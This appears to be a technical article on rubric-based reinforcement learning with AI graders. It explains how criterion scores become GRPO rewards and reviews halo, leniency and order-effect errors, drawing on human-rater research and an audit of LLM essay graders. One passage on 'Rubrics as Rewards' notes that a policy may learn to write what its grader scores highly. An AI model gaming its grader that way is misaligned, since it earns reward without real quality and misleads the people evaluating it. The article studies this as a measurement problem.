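# Halo, leniency and order effects in multi-criterion AI grading for reward signals

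## How criterion scores become a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains one language model, the policy, on grades from another, the grader. The policy writes answers to a prompt, and the grader scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria with weights. A formula turns the scores into a single number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. Papers also call the grader an "LLM judge" or a "verifier".

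Developers use the method mainly where no program can check the answer. For example, no equivalent of a code test suite can verify that a medical explanation is complete, safe and clear. Teachers and managers have long faced the same difficulty, and psychologists who study performance appraisal have catalogued the errors people make when they rate work on several scales: they let one impression influence every score, score too high or too low, and let earlier scores influence later ones. A language model can make the same errors, and when its scores serve as rewards, the policy learns from those errors.

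### From prompt to verdicts

Take an invented prompt: a traveller with diabetes asks how to store insulin on a two-week trip to a hot country. The rubric has three criteria:

- The response gives correct temperature limits for opened and unopened insulin (weight 5).
- The response explains a way to keep insulin cool without freezing it (weight 3).
- The response advises packing insulin in checked luggage, where it may freeze or go missing (weight −2).

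The third criterion describes a fault, so a response that meets it loses points.

The policy receives only the prompt and writes several responses, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. One of them, response C, gives the right temperatures, recommends an evaporative cooling pouch, and suggests putting the spare pens in checked luggage. The grader receives the prompt, the response and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. For response C, all three verdicts should be "met".

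The grader may also receive material that the policy never gets. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) built questions and rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Their grader read the source passage alongside each response, but the policy answered without it. They kept the grader frozen throughout training and sampled its output with little randomness, so that it would score the same response similarly each time. If their software could not parse the grader's reply, the response received a reward of zero.

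### From verdicts to a reward

The verdicts become a reward through a weighted sum:

r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if it does not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this form of the formula in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The denominator adds up only the positive weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 1, however long the rubric is. Response C gets (5 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. A response that gave the luggage advice and met no other criterion would get −0.25.

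A reward of 0.75 has no fixed meaning for the policy. The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dates from 2024 and compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the response's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / sd

The mean and standard deviation (sd) are calculated from the rewards in the group. The sd figures below use the number of responses as the divisor, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does; some software uses one less than that number. For four responses to the insulin prompt, the mean reward is 0.625 and the sd is 0.319.

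| Response | Temperatures (5) | Cooling (3) | Checked luggage (−2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | not met | 1.000 | +1.18 |
| B | met | not met | not met | 0.625 | 0.00 |
| C | met | met | met | 0.750 | +0.39 |
| D | not met | met | met | 0.125 | −1.57 |

GRPO then assigns each response's advantage to every token (word or word fragment) in that response. This makes the tokens of A and C more probable and those of D less probable. Two safeguards usually keep the change small. A clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update, and a penalty discourages drifting from the starting model.

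Response B meets the heaviest criterion, but its reward equals the group's mean, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages it. The update reinforces C's bad luggage advice along with its good temperatures, because the weighted sum combines their separate criterion scores into one reward.

Because each response is compared with the others in its group, a wrong verdict on one also changes the advantages of the rest. If the grader misses the luggage advice in C and nothing else changes, C's reward rises to 1.000, A's advantage falls from 1.18 to 0.87, and B's falls from zero to −0.17.

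Dividing by the sd also makes the advantages larger when the rewards in a group vary little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If three responses score 0.75 and the fourth scores 0.76, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, more than response A got above for beating the mean by 0.375. A grading error of 0.01 can therefore determine which response the update favors when the responses are otherwise equal. Bhattarai and colleagues set the advantages to zero when all the rewards are equal. They also compare each response's reward with the mean reward of the *other* responses, which makes the numerator a third larger in a group of four but only about 3% larger in their groups of 32.

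### What the builder has to choose

The verdicts above were binary, but a builder can instead ask for graded scores, say from 0 to 10, and divide them by ten. If response C names the cooling pouch but never explains how to use it, a grader might give it 6 on the second criterion. C's reward is then (5 + 3 × 0.6 − 2) / 8 = 0.60. Graded scores separate responses that a yes-or-no verdict would leave tied, which matters because a group in which every response ties provides no training signal for GRPO.

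Zhang and colleagues compared graded scores with binary verdicts by training small policies, of about 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on each. Graded scores produced fewer ties in all eight settings and the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, though many of the margins were smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Graded scores were no more accurate than binary verdicts overall, and with the stronger of the two graders they agreed less often with reference labels.

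A second choice is whether the grader writes an explanation before the verdict, after it, or not at all. In the same experiments, giving the verdict first and then explaining it produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker grader. Explaining first is the common default because a model is thought to judge better once it has worked through the evidence, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken explanation can make the verdict wrong too. Either order leaves an explanation that a person can audit later.

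Joint grading scores all criteria in one call to the grader, while separate grading makes one call per criterion. Bhattarai and colleagues graded jointly. Each of their training steps covered 64 prompts with 32 responses each, which required 2,048 calls, and these calls took up most of the running time. Their rubrics had 5 to 10 criteria, so separate grading would have needed about 10,000 to 20,000 calls per step. Joint grading avoids the extra calls but is somewhat less accurate, and because all the criteria are in the same call, their scores can influence one another.

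### Prompted graders and reward models

A prompted grader is a general language model with instructions. To build a reward model, developers instead collect human judgments, typically about which of two responses is better, and train a network to predict them. The network takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score without writing out a judgment. Some reward models output a separate score for each attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity, and a formula combines them, which superficially resembles rubric grading.

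Adding a criterion to a prompted grader takes one new sentence in the prompt, while adding one to a multi-attribute reward model requires new labelled examples and another round of training. The reward model is not given a list of criteria, so list order cannot affect its scores. Those scores can still agree too much, either because the people who labelled the training data let one impression influence all their ratings, or because all the model's outputs are computed from the same internal representation of the response.

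The generative reward model, a language model with extra training in applying a rubric, falls between the two. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several frontier models score each response independently, took the median score for each criterion, and then trained a smaller model to reproduce those medians in a fixed format. Taking the median removes occasional errors by a single frontier model, but the smaller model still learns any error that most of them share.

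### Where rubric rewards came from

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts three levels of rubric detail from educational assessment to language models. Holistic rubrics give one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics consist of minimal yes-or-no propositions like those in the insulin example.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written criteria in language model training back to Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model criticised and compared responses according to a fixed set of principles. Rule Based Rewards followed in 2024 and used small, combinable rules as direct rewards for safe behaviour. Neither method's developers wrote a separate set of criteria for each prompt.

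In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own rubric. For about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, they had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria each, based on a reference answer. They converted each criterion's label into a weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". They worded pitfall criteria so that avoiding the fault satisfied them, so all the weights were positive. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. They note that checking an answer against a known solution is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion.

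"Rubrics as Rewards" compared two ways of turning criteria into a reward. In one, the grader judged each criterion separately and the results were combined in a weighted sum. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. Training on the overall rating worked best. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the test, so a policy may have learned to write what that grader scores highly, a problem that doesn't affect the multiple-choice result.

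Only part of the improvement came from the criteria. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, training with plain ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Showing the grader a reference answer, still without a rubric, raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. The winning method also has a drawback, since it gives only a single overall rating and so leaves no criterion scores to inspect for grading errors.

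By 2026, developers of large commercial models were using the approach. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the companies only partly document their practice. For example, GLM-5's developers define criteria for chat and role-playing data that include instruction following, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialist models that it later merged into DeepSeek-V4.

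Rubric scores often make up only part of the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the grader scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the weighted result accounts for half of the reward. The other half comes from format, citations and use of search.

### Halo, leniency and order effects

Suppose careful human graders would give response C a 6 out of 10 for its explanation of cooling, because it recommends the pouch without saying how to use it. Each error below could raise that score to an 8.

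Halo occurs when scores on different criteria agree more than the qualities they measure do. Response C states its temperatures exactly and reads well, and this good overall impression raises its cooling score to 8. Some of the agreement between scores is genuine, because a response that gets one thing right often gets others right. Researchers call this part true halo.

Halo weakens one of the main arguments for rubrics. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel in the weighted sum, so with ten equally weighted criteria the variance of the error falls to a tenth. They add that correlated errors do not average away, and halo causes correlated errors.

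Leniency is a grader's tendency to score above a reference standard, and severity is the tendency to score below it. A lenient grader gives the cooling explanation an 8 and scores most other responses about two points too high as well. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that models small enough to self-host were often too lenient when they graded rubrics directly.

An order effect is a change in a score caused by the position of a criterion in the grading prompt or by the order in which the prompt lists the levels of the scale. For example, the grader gives response C a 6 for its cooling explanation when that criterion comes first and an 8 when it follows the temperature criterion, which the response fully meets.

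Halo, leniency or an order effect could each put the same score of 8 in the training log, and a builder can't tell from the score alone which error produced it. Checking for halo requires ratings of many responses on several criteria, checking for leniency requires trusted reference scores, and checking for order effects requires a second grading with the prompt rearranged.

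## What counts as halo, and what human raters taught about it

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described a pattern in army officers' ratings of their men. One rater had scored 137 aviation cadets on several qualities, and an early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports that the scores for intelligence correlated .64 with those for character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.)

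The figure for physique is the hardest to believe, because a man's build is a poor guide to his intelligence. Thorndike's explanation, according to *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), was that a rater forms one view of a person, good or bad, and scores every quality to match.

### True and illusory halo

Even the figure for physique does not prove an error by itself, because the ratings don't show how closely the two qualities went together in these particular cadets. Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, separated true halo from illusory halo, the part of the correlation that raters add. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay*, writes the error as a subtraction:

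halo error = observed correlation − true correlation

If the true correlation between intelligence and physique were .20, the rater's halo error would be .31. The error can also be negative, when a rater's scores for two qualities correlate less than the qualities actually do.

A general impression is one source of illusory halo. Cooper suggested another, called systematic distortion, in which a rater's beliefs about which qualities go together shape the scores. Unlike a general impression, which moves all the scores together, such a belief links particular pairs. For example, a grader that associates precise writing with thoroughness might give an insulin answer with exact temperatures a higher score for cooling but leave its tone score unchanged. According to Tallarigo, researchers have found systematic distortion mostly when raters worked from memory, knew little about the job or hardly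 knew the person they were rating.

Cooper tested the idea by asking people how similar they thought various aspects of job performance were, then comparing their answers with the correlations in actual ratings. In one data set with known true scores, the pattern of correlations in the ratings matched the similarity judgments at .55 and the true scores at .89, so the raters had mostly followed what they saw. They had rated each videotape immediately after watching it, which left little chance for memory to distort the ratings.

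Saal and colleagues also use the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between strong and weak halo. In strong halo, an overall impression changes a score even though the rater has all the information needed to judge that quality separately. In weak halo, the impression only affects how the rater interprets ambiguous evidence. An AI grader has the whole response in its prompt, so if it marks down a complete cooling explanation because the rest of the answer is poor, the halo is strong. The rise from 6 to 8 in response C's cooling score is closer to weak halo, because the response leaves the use of the pouch unclear. Nisbett and Wilson held that only an experiment can demonstrate strong halo.

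### Halo as a number

Most researchers have instead calculated halo from ordinary ratings. Suppose a rater scores many responses on K criteria. The simplest index is the mean correlation over all pairs of criteria:

r̄ = Σ rⱼₖ / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here rⱼₖ is the correlation between the scores on criteria j and k, and a higher mean suggests more halo.

Another index measures how far the scores for a single response spread around their own average:

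sᵢ² = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ)² / (K − 1)

In this formula, xᵢₖ is the score of response i on criterion k, and x̄ᵢ is the response's average score. A small spread suggests halo, because the rater has scored the response nearly the same on every criterion. The two indices can conflict on raw scores. A rater who gives every essay four points more for spelling than for argument produces a wide spread, yet the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. The conflict disappears once the scores on each criterion have the same mean and a variance of 1, because the average of sᵢ² then equals 1 − r̄. Tallarigo credits Pulakos, Schmitt and Ostroff with showing this equivalence in 1986.

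Neither index allows for true halo. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, by Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann, traces an index that tries to do so back to 1925, and *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* also warns that the natural part of a correlation is difficult to separate from the halo. The index is a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two criteria that remains after removing overall quality:

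p = (r₁₂ − r₁₀r₂₀) / √[(1 − r₁₀²)(1 − r₂₀²)]

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two criteria and 0 for overall quality.

In the invented example below, two raters each score a different set of four insulin answers and happen to give identical scores. Both raters get every temperature score right.

| Answer | Temperatures (score and true value) | Cooling, score from either rater | Cooling, true value for Rater 1's answers | Cooling, true value for Rater 2's answers |
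|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation with temperatures | | .80 | .80 | .00 |

The raw correlation is .80 for both raters, and every other figure calculated from their scores alone is also the same for both. Rater 1 made no mistakes, so the true correlation is also .80 and the halo error is .80 − .80 = 0. For Rater 2, the true correlation is 0, so the halo error is .80 − 0 = .80. Rater 2 took two points off the cooling score when the temperatures were weak and added two when they were strong. The mean is 5 in every column, so a check for leniency would find none.

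The partial correlation does separate the raters if overall quality is the average of the *true* scores. It is −1 for Rater 1 and +1 for Rater 2. These values are extreme because the example has only two criteria and four answers. Accurate scoring should produce a negative value here, because when two answers have the same overall quality, the one with better temperatures must have worse cooling advice.

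The index fails if overall quality is the rater's own average score. That average contains the halo, so removing it also removes much of the halo. The remaining parts of the scores tend to correlate negatively across criteria even when the rater is accurate, at about −.25 for five equally variable criteria with independent errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, instead predicted each score with a model fitted to a whole panel of AI essay graders, then correlated the prediction errors across criteria. This avoids relying on one grader's average, but it would still count an impression shared by the whole panel as quality.

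### Different indices, different verdicts

Saal and colleagues reviewed 22 studies from 1975 to 1977 and found that researchers mostly agreed on what halo meant: a failure to distinguish between separate aspects of someone's behaviour. They did not agree on how to measure it. Besides the mean correlation and the spread, some ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain all the correlations, and took fewer dimensions as a sign of more halo. Others had several raters score the same people and calculated a ratio of mean squares (a measure of variance):

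MS(raters × ratees) / MS(raters × ratees × criteria)

The ratio is high when raters disagree more about a person as a whole than about that person's particular qualities. A rater who dislikes one employee and marks them down on everything would raise it, but it stays low if all the raters share the dislike. Other studies used the same statistic to measure disagreement between raters, so one result could count as evidence of two supposedly different faults.

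The choice of index could decide a study's conclusion. Downey, Lahey and Saal had police sergeants rate their subordinates on graphic rating scales and mixed standard scales, then calculated all four indices. The correlations showed less halo on the graphic scales, the spread and the ratio showed less on the mixed standard scales, and the factor analysis showed no difference. In *The halo effect* (1983), Fox, Bizman and Herrmann compared the same four indices with 125 Israeli managers and found that the indices fell into two groups that measured different things.

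Eight of the 22 studies also had a basic design flaw, because many raters scored only one person, as students do when they rate a teacher. If the scores are all high and close together, the raters may be lenient and prone to halo, or the teacher may be good at everything. No statistic can separate these explanations without ratings of other people. The same problem arises when a builder grades one response a hundred times and finds that its criterion scores always agree.

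### Does halo make ratings less accurate?

Researchers used halo indices because they assumed that more halo meant worse ratings. Murphy and Balzer checked this assumption in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), which combined 10 studies with 1,096 participants. They compared measures of halo, leniency and range restriction (a failure to spread people out on the scale) with four kinds of accuracy that the psychologist Lee Cronbach had defined in 1955:

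- Elevation is how close a rater's overall average is to the true average.
- Differential elevation is how well the rater orders people by overall performance.
- Stereotype accuracy is how well the rater orders the criteria, for example by noticing that a group is better at planning than at speaking.
- Differential accuracy is how well the rater tells people apart on each separate criterion.

Error measures were almost unrelated to accuracy. The average correlation between them was .05, and the 90th percentile of the corrected correlations was only .11. Murphy and Balzer advised against using error measures as a substitute for accuracy.

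Tallarigo's experiment shows that a halo index can be a poor guide to accuracy even when real halo error does harm. The 293 participants each watched four videotaped lectures and rated the lecturers on eight aspects of their teaching. Their ratings were highly correlated across aspects, which would usually be read as halo, but the expert scores for the same tapes correlated at about .95. By that standard, 88% of the raters had *negative* halo error, meaning that they separated the aspects too much. Raters with higher raw correlations tended to have better stereotype and differential accuracy, while raters whose correlations were further from the true one, in either direction, tended to have worse accuracy of both kinds.

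An inconsistent grader could have halo even when its measured halo error is negative, because random mistakes lower the correlations between scores. Suppose the true correlation between two criteria is .90, and 30% of the variance in each score is random noise. Without halo, the expected correlation between the scores is .90 × .70 = .63. If halo raises it to .75, the halo error (observed minus true correlation) is −.15, even though halo added .12.

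Halo can improve accuracy. Suppose a response deserves 7 on all five criteria, but an erratic rater would give it 7, 5, 9, 8 and 6. If halo pulls each score halfway to the average, the scores become 7, 6, 8, 7.5 and 6.5, which halves every error. Now suppose another response deserves 7 on four criteria and 3 on the fifth, and the rater judges each correctly. The same pull raises the 3 to 4.6 and lowers each 7 to 6.6. Halo therefore helps when a response's quality is even across criteria and hurts when it is uneven, which is also when a policy can learn more from separate criterion scores.

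How much halo a rater shows also depends on what they are rating. In *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, Murphy and Anhalt (1992) found that raters' halo errors were moderately stable when the people and the recorded behaviour stayed the same. The correlation between a rater's earlier and later halo errors was only .20 when the behaviour changed and .18 when the people changed as well, so a single halo figure for each rater would have predicted little about their halo errors when rating different behaviour.

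Psychologists disagree about how true halo relates to halo error. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Murphy and Reynolds showed raters sets of videotapes that differed widely in true halo. Only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between ratings, which suggests that those correlations mostly came from the raters. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (1997), Solomonson and Lance found no relation between the two, as we would expect if a rater's general impression raises the correlations between ratings by a similar amount however strongly the qualities themselves are correlated.

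By then, some researchers wanted to abandon the indices. *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (Balzer and Sulsky, 1992) argued that psychologists had no agreed definition of halo and that its various measures were only weakly related. It suggested that halo might be more useful for studying how raters think than for judging the quality of ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, 1993) went further, concluding that every major part of the standard view was wrong or problematic. That view held that halo is common, that it is a rater's error with true and illusory components, that it inflates correlations because a general evaluation influences specific judgments, and that it does harm and should therefore be removed. The paper proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

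The moratorium makes sense for studies that have only a table of ratings. A lower halo index is an especially poor goal. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) found that training raters to avoid errors reduced halo without making their ratings more accurate. But Murphy, Jako and Anhalt did not show that general impressions never distort scores, and they called for research that separates actual halo errors from apparent ones.

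### How much of the agreement is real?

Evidence from workplaces suggests that true halo is large. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies that reported correlations between different ratings of the same workers. After correcting for halo error and three other sources of measurement error, they still found a general factor, a single underlying dimension that all the ratings share, which accounted for 60% of the variance.

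Researchers can estimate how much a rater's own impression contributes to the correlation between criteria by comparing correlations within one rater's scores to correlations between two raters' scores. A supervisor's private impression of a worker can affect both scores if that supervisor rates both planning and teamwork, but not if another supervisor rates one of them. The correlation between two raters' scores is lower partly because raters seldom agree perfectly, so researchers must correct for that before making the comparison.

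Halo inflated the correlations between criteria in a single rater's scores by 33% for supervisors and 63% for colleagues. At those rates, a true correlation of .50 would appear as about .67 in a supervisor's ratings and .82 in a colleague's. The true correlation and the halo are therefore both substantial, and a builder who tried to reduce the correlation between criteria to zero would remove real information along with the error.

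But the 60% figure depends on the corrections. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (2024) gives the general factor's share of the *uncorrected* correlations between raters as 27.4%. It also cites earlier work in which differences between the people rated explained only 21–25% of the variance in ratings. The general factor also has no agreed meaning. Viswesvaran and Ones wrote in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (2000) that halo peculiar to individual raters could not explain it alone, but that researchers had not settled what did. A reputation that every supervisor has heard about could influence all their ratings, and so look like real performance even when raters are compared.

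### What essay raters respond to

Essays are closer than job performance to what AI graders score, and researchers can examine the same text the rater read. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) had 200 trainee primary teachers rate short English stories by sixth-grade learners. Each trainee rated four stories, drawn from a pool of 34, on nine criteria. Two experts had already scored the stories, and a separate analysis found no sign of halo in their ratings.

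For each criterion, a regression predicted the trainees' scores from the experts' scores on all nine criteria. If trainees judge grammar on its own merits, only the experts' grammar scores should predict theirs. If the experts' spelling scores also predict the trainees' grammar scores when the experts' grammar scores are held constant, that counts as halo. The table gives the results for four criteria.

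| Criterion the trainees rated | Correlation with experts on that criterion | Effect of the experts' score on the same criterion | Largest significant effects of other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | .49 | .45 | vocabulary .20, spelling .13 |
| Correctness of grammar | .50 | .10 (not significant) | spelling .27, vocabulary .24 |
| Complexity of grammar | .50 | .16 (not significant) | vocabulary .32, spelling .22 |
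| Communicative effect | .39 | .01 (not significant) | coherence .14, spelling .14 |

The trainees agreed with the experts about equally well on punctuation and grammar, but their punctuation scores reflected the punctuation, while their grammar scores mostly reflected spelling and vocabulary. A builder who checked only the agreement with experts on each criterion would have accepted both sets of scores. Across the whole study, vocabulary and spelling each influenced the scores on seven of the eight other criteria.

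These results may overstate the halo. The trainees first gave each story an overall rating, which could have encouraged them to score from a general impression, and 77% of them had never assessed English texts. The experts' scores also contain some error. If their grammar scores don't fully capture the quality of a story's grammar, and stories with good grammar usually have good spelling, part of grammar's effect will appear in the regression as an effect of spelling.

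### Designs that can identify error

The most direct way to find halo error is to use responses with known true scores. Borman's 1977 study, *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, had 14 experts rate videotaped performances before 146 students did. The experts agreed closely (median correlation .97), so Borman used their average ratings as true scores. In this type of study, researchers decide how good each performance should be on each criterion, write and film scripts to match, then check that the experts' ratings agree with the plan. The plan matters because experts who work only from impressions may share the same halo. Someone testing an AI grader could also write answers to specification, including many that are strong on one criterion and weak on another.

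Researchers can test for halo without a complete set of true scores by changing one quality of a response and checking whether the scores for the other qualities change. Trüb and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn in which raters gave high content scores to a well-spelled, grammatical text that did not cover the required content, even when they had a rubric. A text with adequate content but poor spelling and grammar received low content scores. In a study by Jansen and colleagues, better spelling raised the scores for five other criteria, including the support of arguments, but not the score for the introduction and conclusion. Such experiments provide much stronger evidence of halo than a correlation does, although the results may apply only to the few texts that the researchers altered. The change must also leave the other qualities unaffected. Bad spelling, for example,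 can make an explanation harder to follow, and a lower score for clarity would then be correct.

The remaining option is to grade the same response under changed conditions, such as by scoring the cooling criterion once alone and once alongside the temperature criterion. Because the response is the same, true halo cannot explain a consistent difference between the scores. This is difficult with people, who remember their first score, but easy with an AI grader that starts each call afresh. Sunkavalli, for example, found that separate grading halved the halo in essay scores. A grader's scores can vary from one call to the next, so each condition needs several repetitions. The comparison shows only that the conditions affect the score, so the builder still needs reference scores to find out which condition gives the more accurate one.

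## Measuring halo in an AI grader

A builder can measure halo in an AI grader in four steps:

1. Have several graders score the same responses on every criterion, more than once.
2. Predict each score from the response's overall quality, then correlate the prediction errors across criteria.
3. Put trained human raters through the same calculation, on the same responses and criteria.
4. Alter one quality of a response and check whether the scores for the other qualities change.

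The first three steps show how much halo a grader has compared with other graders and with people. Only the fourth step can show whether one quality affects the score for another.

### Scoring the same essays with every grader

Sunkavalli carried out the first three steps with 12 language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The audit covered 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Each model scored every Portuguese essay three times on the exam's five criteria, giving all five scores in a single call. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40.

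In this crossed design, every grader scores every essay. This matters for halo because the correlation between criteria depends on the essays. A grader that received many essays with good arguments and poor grammar would show lower correlations than one whose essays were each either good or bad at both, even if the two graded the same way. Human raters seldom have time to score every essay, but all 110,571 calls in this study cost about $460.

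### From scores to a halo figure

The next step is to remove overall quality from the scores. Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that separates the quality of the work from the habits of the rater:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a grader chooses level k of the scale, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability that it chooses the level below. θ is the essay's overall quality, α is the grader's severity and δ is the criterion's difficulty. ρ accounts for differences between repetitions, and τₖ accounts for some levels being harder to reach than others.

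From these estimates, the model calculates an expected score for each essay, grader and criterion. The residual is the difference between the actual and expected scores, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts:

z = (actual score − expected score) / sd

Suppose the model predicts that a grader will give an essay 120 on all five criteria, but the grader gives it 160 on all five. All five residuals are positive. If the same grader gives another essay 120 on every criterion when the model predicts 160, all five are negative. When this happens often, the residuals for different criteria rise and fall together. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between a grader's residuals over all ten pairs of criteria. Strictness alone doesn't raise this average, because α already accounts for severity.

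The graders' raw scores on different criteria correlated at .48 to .79. Their residuals correlated at only .15 to .49, with a mean of .26, so overall quality explained much of the raw correlation. Halo also varied between graders that performed about equally well on the usual measure, correlation with human total scores. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored .50 and .51 on that measure, but their residual halo was .38 and .15, respectively.

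A positive residual correlation can reflect real differences between essays as well as grader error. The model gives each essay only one overall quality, so if some essays are strong in both grammar and vocabulary but weak in argument, an accurate grader's residuals for grammar and vocabulary will be positively correlated. It helps to check all ten correlations as well as their average, because a general impression tends to raise all of them, while a real link between two qualities raises some and lowers others. A grader can also produce high correlations by correctly judging an essay to be better than the rest of the panel thought.

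### Comparing graders with people

A residual halo of .26 is hard to interpret without a human figure to compare it with. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered the prediction that AI graders would show more halo than trained human raters, by more than .10. The human figures came from ASAP essay sets 7 and 8, which pairs of trained raters had scored on several traits. The human raters' average residual halo was .148, against .264 for the AI graders, so the difference of .116 was just above the predicted minimum.

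But the AI figure came from Portuguese essays and the human figure from English ones, with different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the 12 models score the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters (the twelfth model's provider had withdrawn it during the study). One Rasch model per set, fitted to the human and AI scores together, gave the opposite result.

| Essays | Scores used to fit the model | AI graders' residual halo | Human raters' residual halo |
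|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | AI graders, with pooled human scores as a reference | .15 to .49 (mean .26) | |
| English set 7 | Human raters only | | .00 to .07 |
| English set 8 | Human raters only | | .26 |
| English set 7 | AI graders and human raters | .07 to .36 (median .19) | .36 and .47 |
| English set 8 | AI graders and human raters | .27 to .58 (median .37) | .53 and .59 |

On both sets, no AI grader showed more halo than the human rater with the higher halo figure. Sunkavalli treats this second comparison as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved, partly because the comparison was not preregistered. Sunkavalli also admits that this comparison might never have been run if the first had failed.

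On set 7, the two human raters had a residual halo of .00 to .07 when the model used only their scores, and .36 and .47 when it also used the AI graders' scores, even though the human scores were the same. The likely reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores. With only the two human raters, an impression they share counts as quality. With 11 AI graders added, the estimate mostly follows the AI graders' scores, so when both humans share a different view of an essay, that difference appears in their residuals on every trait.

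The joint fit may therefore have favoured the AI graders, because it would count an impression that most AI graders shared as quality. A fairer test would use a separate group of experts to judge the essays' quality. Until someone runs that test, a builder shouldn't assume that AI graders have more or less halo than trained people, or compare halo figures from studies that used different essays or fitted the model to different raters. Raw and residual correlations are also easy to mix by accident, as Sunkavalli did in an early version of the analysis.

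### Scoring the same essays in separate calls

A builder can avoid choosing a baseline by comparing a grader with itself. Sunkavalli had the six cheapest models rescore 125 of the Portuguese essays with a separate call for each criterion, 3,750 calls in all. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six models improved.

Because the essays were the same, the drop can't be true halo. The remaining .16 could be true halo, or it could be halo that separate calls don't prevent, since the grader still reads the whole essay each time and can form the same general impression.

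Part of the drop could come from random noise, because Sunkavalli's graders sampled their output at a temperature of 0.7. In a joint call, one unusually high score may pull up the scores that follow, while separate calls make independent random errors, which lower the correlation between criteria. A replication should use the same number of repetitions in both conditions. It should also check the new scores against reference scores, because Pulakos's trained raters showed less halo without becoming more accurate.

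The test was exploratory and covered only one set of essays, but some developers already grade each criterion separately as a precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for instance, graded one criterion at a time in its main experiments, citing research on halo in human raters.

### When criteria rank models alike

Without these controls, even a very high correlation is hard to interpret. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues studied four AI graders on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The graders compared each model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. In one of the main settings, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above .93. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the graders could not meaningfully tell the criteria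 apart.

Some of that correlation is probably true halo, because the models being compared were so unequal, ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125M will tend to give answers that are less correct, less complete and worse written, so even an accurate grader would rank the models in much the same order on several criteria. The grading prompt also linked correctness with conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both, although it instructed the graders not to mix criteria.

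Feuer and colleagues also had graders judge correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed a lot, but the models stayed in largely the same order, which the researchers took as evidence that joint grading had not caused the problem. The order could be stable because some models are better than others, or because a grader formed the same general impression in every call. The changed scores show that a criterion's score depends on whether the grader sees the other criteria.

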